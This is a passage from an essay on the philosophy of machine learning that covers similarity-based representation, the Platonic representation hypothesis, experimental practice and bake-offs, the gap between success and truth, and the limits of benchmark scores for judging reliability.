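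They are right about nature, and Duin would agree with much of it, since he too holds that patterns exist because observers define them. But Scantamburlo's main claim is about what researchers assume, whether or not it is true. The objection is stronger against her analogy with other sciences, because Darwin's theory changed what biologists believed about species, while a switch from features to similarities could simply be a switch to a better tool.

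### Whether the shift came

In 2013 Scantamburlo judged that the similarity-based approach was "far from seriously challenging the traditional paradigm", because its methods were scattered and had no common theory. She saw signs of change in spectral clustering and in a new theory of learning with similarity functions. She included kernel methods with reservations, because many researchers still understood them as a way of creating more features. Pelillo listed more signs in his 2017 lecture *Through the Philosopher's Glass*, including metric learning and the mining of graphs. But he still put a question mark after "Signs of a transition", and he described the current view as treating similarity as a by-product of vectors.

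By then, deep networks, which learn their own features, had answered Pelillo and Scantamburlo's complaint that experts often cannot name good features. The learned features form a vector, so the difficulty that was supposed to weaken the vector approach ended up strengthening it.

Their complaint about context fared better. Current language models rely on attention, in which the network recalculates each word's vector in light of the others. It computes a query vector qᵢ and a key vector kᵢ for every word i. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ determines how much word j counts for word i, and the new vector for word i is a mixture of contributions from all the words, weighted accordingly. As a result, "bank" has a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The dominant method therefore has a relational operation at its centre. Because queries and keys are different vectors, word i can matter more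 to word j than j does to i, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Comparisons between vectors can therefore break the rules of Euclidean space. The field became more relational without the change of representation that Scantamburlo expected.

Researchers have recently asked whether the learned vectors have something relational in common. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on one statistical model of reality as they get larger and better, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Researchers can't directly compare two networks' coordinates, so they compare the relations between items in each network. One way is to list each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks and count how many appear in both lists. With n items, unrelated networks would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of these neighbours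 by chance, which is 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. Other measures compare the overall pattern of similarities.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such overall scores rise with the length of the vectors even when two networks have nothing in common. Taking the best match among many layers also favours deeper networks. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one network to see what score chance would give. After this correction, most of the overall convergence disappeared. The networks still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Aristotle's account of relations. Watanabe had used Aristotle's name for the opposite view, that fixed properties of single objects determine their class.

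The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the way it treats the best-matching layers could by itself remove the overall convergence, so they regard that question as open. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on one overall measure of similarity and trained ones only 0.612, which suggests that part of the likeness comes from their shared design rather than from learning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to.

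These researchers ask whether networks agree, not whether a field has changed its paradigm, so any conclusion about Scantamburlo's view is an inference. The shared neighbourhoods do support her view somewhat. If networks with different coordinates agree about which things are alike, it is hard to regard any one network's features as the essences of those things. But the measures compare only relations, so they could not have found any other kind of agreement. The networks' neighbourhoods also come from distances between learned vectors, so similarity is a by-product of vectors, as Pelillo said in 2017.

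## Benchmarks, engineering success and reliability

Researchers compare methods by scoring them on examples held back from training, whether the methods describe objects by features or by similarities. Scantamburlo rejects the argument, suggested by this shared practice, that machine learning is mature because it has become an experimental science. Her reasons are also relevant to how far anyone should trust a system that scores well.

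### The experimental turn

In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) argued that most learning algorithms were too complex for mathematical analysis, so researchers would have to find out by experiment when they worked and why. In such an experiment, the researcher changes one thing across several runs, such as the algorithm or the amount of noise in the data, and measures how performance responds. He also suggested switching off one component of a program to see what gets worse, much as neuroscientists remove a small area of the brain to learn what it does.

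Langley also wanted researchers to compare every score with a sensible standard. If 90 per cent of the examples belong to one class, a program that always guesses that class scores 90 per cent, so a learner's score of 91 per cent is unimpressive. But if 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, a learner that scores 69 per cent is doing well, because about 70 per cent is the best anyone could expect.

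Shared data made such comparisons easy. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the source of the spam data, the doctoral student David Aha created it in 1987. Scantamburlo dates it about ten years too late, to the late 1990s, perhaps because researchers used to cite it as "Blake and Merz 1998". UCI (2019) reports that Aha waited until he had at least 25 datasets before he publicised the repository. The list UCI issued in March 1990 has 48 (UCI 1990), and Scantamburlo counted 244. The correct date makes the quick answer slightly more tempting, since researchers had been testing their programs on common data for a quarter of a century by the time of her count.

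Scantamburlo objects that "there is more to science than simply experimental analysis" and doubts that a single scientific method exists, but she does not develop the point. Drummond makes a more specific objection in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*. He thinks the field ignored most of Langley's advice. Langley had written that experiments are worthwhile only if they help explain why a method succeeds or fails. He also expected statistical tests to be rare, because researchers control the program and, with artificial data, its environment too. By Drummond's account, the usual experiment became a "bake-off", in which the researcher runs two algorithms on some of the UCI datasets, applies a statistical test to the difference in their scores, and declares the one with more significant wins the better.

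A statistically significant difference can be too small to be useful. Suppose one classifier is right 90 per cent of the time and another 90.2 per cent. If they are tested on separate sets of 1,000 items, the difference between their scores typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance, which hides the gain. With a million items each, it varies by only about 0.04 points, so the same 0.2-point gain is highly significant. Drummond prefers confidence intervals, which show both the size of a gain and its uncertainty. He also complains that authors often tune their own algorithm carefully but run its rival on default settings.

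The datasets themselves may misrepresent the task. Drummond's example is Splice, a collection of DNA sequences with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although the ratio in actual DNA is about 1 to 20. A classifier that labelled 95 per cent of each kind correctly would have an accuracy of 95 per cent at either ratio. On the balanced data, 95 of every 100 sequences it flagged as positive would be real positives. But among 2,100 natural sequences, 100 positive and 2,000 negative, it would flag 95 positives and 100 negatives, so more than half of the flagged sequences would be wrong.

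Drummond criticizes researchers for performing a ritual that looks like experimental science but teaches them little about their algorithms. He does not want to abolish evaluation, and he grants that large gains in accuracy once represented real progress. If he is right, the growth of the repository and the spread of statistical tests are weak evidence of maturity, even in the everyday sense.

### Truth and use

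One could reply that explanation was never the field's aim. The pattern recognition pioneer Theo Pavlidis held that the field is engineering because its members design machines that read documents, count blood cells and inspect parts. In his view, they should solve important special cases and stop looking for general techniques that solve everything. Ulrike von Luxburg and her colleagues similarly wanted researchers to study clustering in the context of its end use. A shop planning its shelves might group customers by what they buy, and the same shop planning its staffing might group them by when they buy. Neither grouping is the true one. On this view, a bake-off is a crude product test, and researchers should develop better ones.

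In *The Science of Pattern Recognition*, Duin and Pękalska defend the opposite view with a comparison to flight. People who built aircraft learned how flying works, partly by imitating birds and partly by departing from them, as when they fixed the wings in place. Later they worked on carrying heavier loads or making less noise, which led them away from the question of how flying works. In the same way, someone who builds a recognition machine can learn how it is possible to generalise from examples. Duin and Pękalska regard this ability as a natural phenomenon and its study as a science.

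Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati (2015), in *Pattern recognition between science and engineering*, reject the choice between the two. They say science and engineering have a "circular, symbiotic relationship". Scantamburlo's thesis uses neural networks as its main historical example. Researchers first devised them to study and imitate the brain. In the 1980s the networks succeeded at practical tasks such as reading zip codes, and by then it was widely accepted that they were not realistic models of the brain. In the other direction, psychologists have used statistical techniques from data analysis to model how people form categories.

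According to Pelillo, the old opposition between science and engineering was based on the assumption that science aims at truth and engineering at use. The 2015 paper ends with some speculations about progress and the evaluation of performance. The thesis chapter that grew out of the same collaboration shows why these speculations matter, relying on Mario Bunge and Larry Laudan, two philosophers who both separate success from truth.

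Bunge divided technological theories into two kinds. A substantive theory applies existing science to a practical task, as when engineers use the theory of gravitation to plan a spacecraft launch. An operative theory comes from applied research and is about action itself. Theories of queues, planning and decision are operative, and they borrow little from physics or biology. Scantamburlo counts the kernel trick as operative because researchers developed it to deal with practical difficulties of representation and generalisation. She thinks engineers produce knowledge of their own, because operative theories can be as abstract and testable as any in science. But Bunge added that although a true theory can support successful practice, practical success is "no objective index" of a theory's truth.

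Laudan reached a similar conclusion about science, which he considered a problem-solving activity. A theory solves a problem if it yields an approximate statement of what needed explaining, whether or not the theory is true. For example, planets usually drift eastwards against the stars but sometimes turn back for a while. Ptolemy solved this problem with a false theory, in which each planet moves on a small circle whose centre moves on a larger one. The problem need not be real either. Some early members of the Royal Society believed sailors' stories about sea serpents and studied the animals' properties as an empirical question.

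Scantamburlo finds the same attitude in pattern recognition. Researchers use the mathematics of evolution to find clusters, for example, without supposing that it explains how anyone recognises a pattern. A theory can predict new cases and still be false. Ptolemy's theory predicted planetary positions that nobody had yet observed, and these new cases did not expose its error. It failed when Galileo turned a telescope on Venus and saw a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's arrangement did not allow. The example answers a possible objection from a philosopher who takes success as a sign of truth, that machine learning has a stricter test than Laudan's because a classifier must get new examples right.

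### A problem solved as posed

The following point about reliability is an inference from these texts, not a claim made in the 2013 paper. If practical success does not establish that a theory is true, a good test score does not establish that a program has learned what its designers intended. The score shows that the program solved the problem as they posed it, with their examples, labels and scoring rule.

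Statistical learning theory makes the condition exact. Pelillo and Scantamburlo present its central result in their 2016 tutorial. Let R(f) be the error of a classifier f over all the cases its source could produce, and let Rₑ(f) be its error on n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ Rₑ(f) + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(δ/4)) / n].

The number h, called the VC dimension, measures the flexibility of the family of classifiers from which f comes. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not in a row, but there is no set of four points for which they can produce every labelling. For classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the 57 spam features with a threshold, h is 58. With 3,000 training messages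 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.33, so one can be 95 per cent confident that the true error is at most about 33 percentage points above the training error.

That guarantee is loose, and a separate test set normally gives a much sharper estimate. The guarantee's strength is that it applies to any source of examples. But like the spam filter's test error, it holds only if the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source.

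An invented example shows how much this matters. A program identifies birds from photographs and gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

so for similar pictures its accuracy is 95 per cent, give or take 1.4 points. Now suppose that every test picture showed the bird in its usual habitat and that the program relied on the background. Among the pictures people actually send in, 30 per cent show birds somewhere else, such as at a garden feeder, and the program gets only 20 per cent of those right. Its accuracy in use is

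0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725,

or 72.5 per cent. A bigger test set of the same kind would not have revealed this. With 100,000 pictures the margin shrinks to about 0.14 points, and the accuracy in use is still 72.5 per cent.

Another article by Loizos Michael, in the special issue that Pelillo edited, concerns predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. Examples include elections, stock markets and spam filtering. Once a filter starts blocking certain words, spammers have a reason to stop using them, so last month's test messages become a poorer guide to next month's mail.

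### Does reliability need a theory?

An ornithologist would have known that a robin at a feeder is still a robin. Such knowledge might protect a system against these failures, but model builders can do without it. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini imagine a neural network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. An engineer who knows nothing about knees could adapt it to detect knee arthritis with new labelled scans of a similar format and perhaps a few adjusted settings.

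They contrast this with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or removed. To apply its equations to the spread of financial risk, economists had to assume that risk passes between firms much as a disease passes between people. Experts can criticise that assumption, and it gives them some idea of where the model might fail. Retraining the network on knees requires no comparable assumption, so experts have less to criticise and must rely more on the score.

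Termine and colleagues accept that theory enters machine learning through the data, since biologists, for example, collect and classify their measurements in the terms of their science, and through the labels, which people write. Users also need theory to interpret the results. Some builders add it deliberately. The designers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used what biologists know about how proteins fold. Termine and colleagues claim that a model can be accurate without such help, where accuracy means performance on new data from the same source. They leave open whether builders ought to use theory to make models robust on other data. Some researchers think robustness requires causal knowledge of the subject, while others point to the success of general-purpose models built without it.

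Nello Cristianini thinks that the field's success and its failures have the same causes. He wrote an essay on the subject for *Machines We Trust*, the volume on dependable AI that Pelillo and Scantamburlo edited, and summarised it in AIhub's *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence* (2020). He describes three shortcuts. Researchers settled for correlations and stopped asking for reasons. They trained their systems on data that people had produced for other purposes. And they replaced what they wanted to know, such as what a user wants, with a proxy that was easier to obtain, such as what the user clicks on. Each choice avoided a problem that was too hard or too expensive at the time. Each can also cause trouble when people apply a method that was harmless in one domain to another.

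The bird program takes the first shortcut, because habitat is correlated with species. A benchmark score is also a proxy for how well a system will do in use, although Cristianini does not make that connection in his summary. His account is useful because it explains why such failures are hard to remove. If they come from the choices that made the systems possible, rather than from carelessness that better engineers could avoid, fixing them may mean giving up some of the convenience.

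Half of Pelillo and Scantamburlo's 2016 tutorial dealt with induction and scientific revolutions. Scantamburlo taught the other half, on ethics, including privacy, fairness and accountability in systems that learn from data.

### What benchmarks are good for

SWE-bench Verified illustrates two ways in which a benchmark score can mislead. It tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software, and for a time it was a standard measure of programming ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, so the test was no longer independent of what they had learned. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, so passing them took more than fixing the problem.

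A score from a single try also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Suppose one model always answers the same 97 of 100 easy questions correctly and always fails the other three. If it has to answer each question correctly five times in a row, it still scores 97 per cent. A second model has an independent 3 per cent chance of error on each attempt at any question. It also scores about 97 per cent on a single try, but only about 86 per cent when it has to answer correctly five times in a row, since 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

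The second model's errors are scattered, so users cannot learn which questions to avoid. However, repeating a question can reveal a random error, whereas the bird program would make the same mistake every time.

Moritz Hardt knows the criticisms of benchmarks well, but in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* he argues that they must have worked in some sense, because the field made its great advances while competing on them. In his view their main product is the ranking of models, not the scores. ImageNet, the picture collection on which deep learning had its breakthrough, provides good evidence for this. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than sampling error would explain,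 but the models that had done better on the old pictures generally did better on the new ones too.

This result fairly answers Drummond, who doubted that bake-offs were much use even for comparing algorithms. It is much less reassuring to someone deciding whether a system is safe to use, who needs the score itself to be reliable. Rankings can also change when conditions change more than they did here. Langley expected the most interesting experiments to be those in which one method wins in one environment and loses in another.

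Checking each output is another way to trust a model's results, and it needs neither a theory of the subject nor a representative test. For example, an AI model can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof passes, it is correct however the model found it, and the model's average score in mathematics is irrelevant. Bunge's warning does not apply either, because a checked proof establishes the truth of what it proves.

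The method works only where someone can write down exactly what a correct answer is. Even in mathematics, the machine checks only the formal statement it is given, and a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended theorem. Nobody can write an exact definition of spam, because whether a message is unwanted depends on who receives it. Software falls between mathematics and spam. Programmers can test a program without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, but they have to write the tests, and many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified were wrong.
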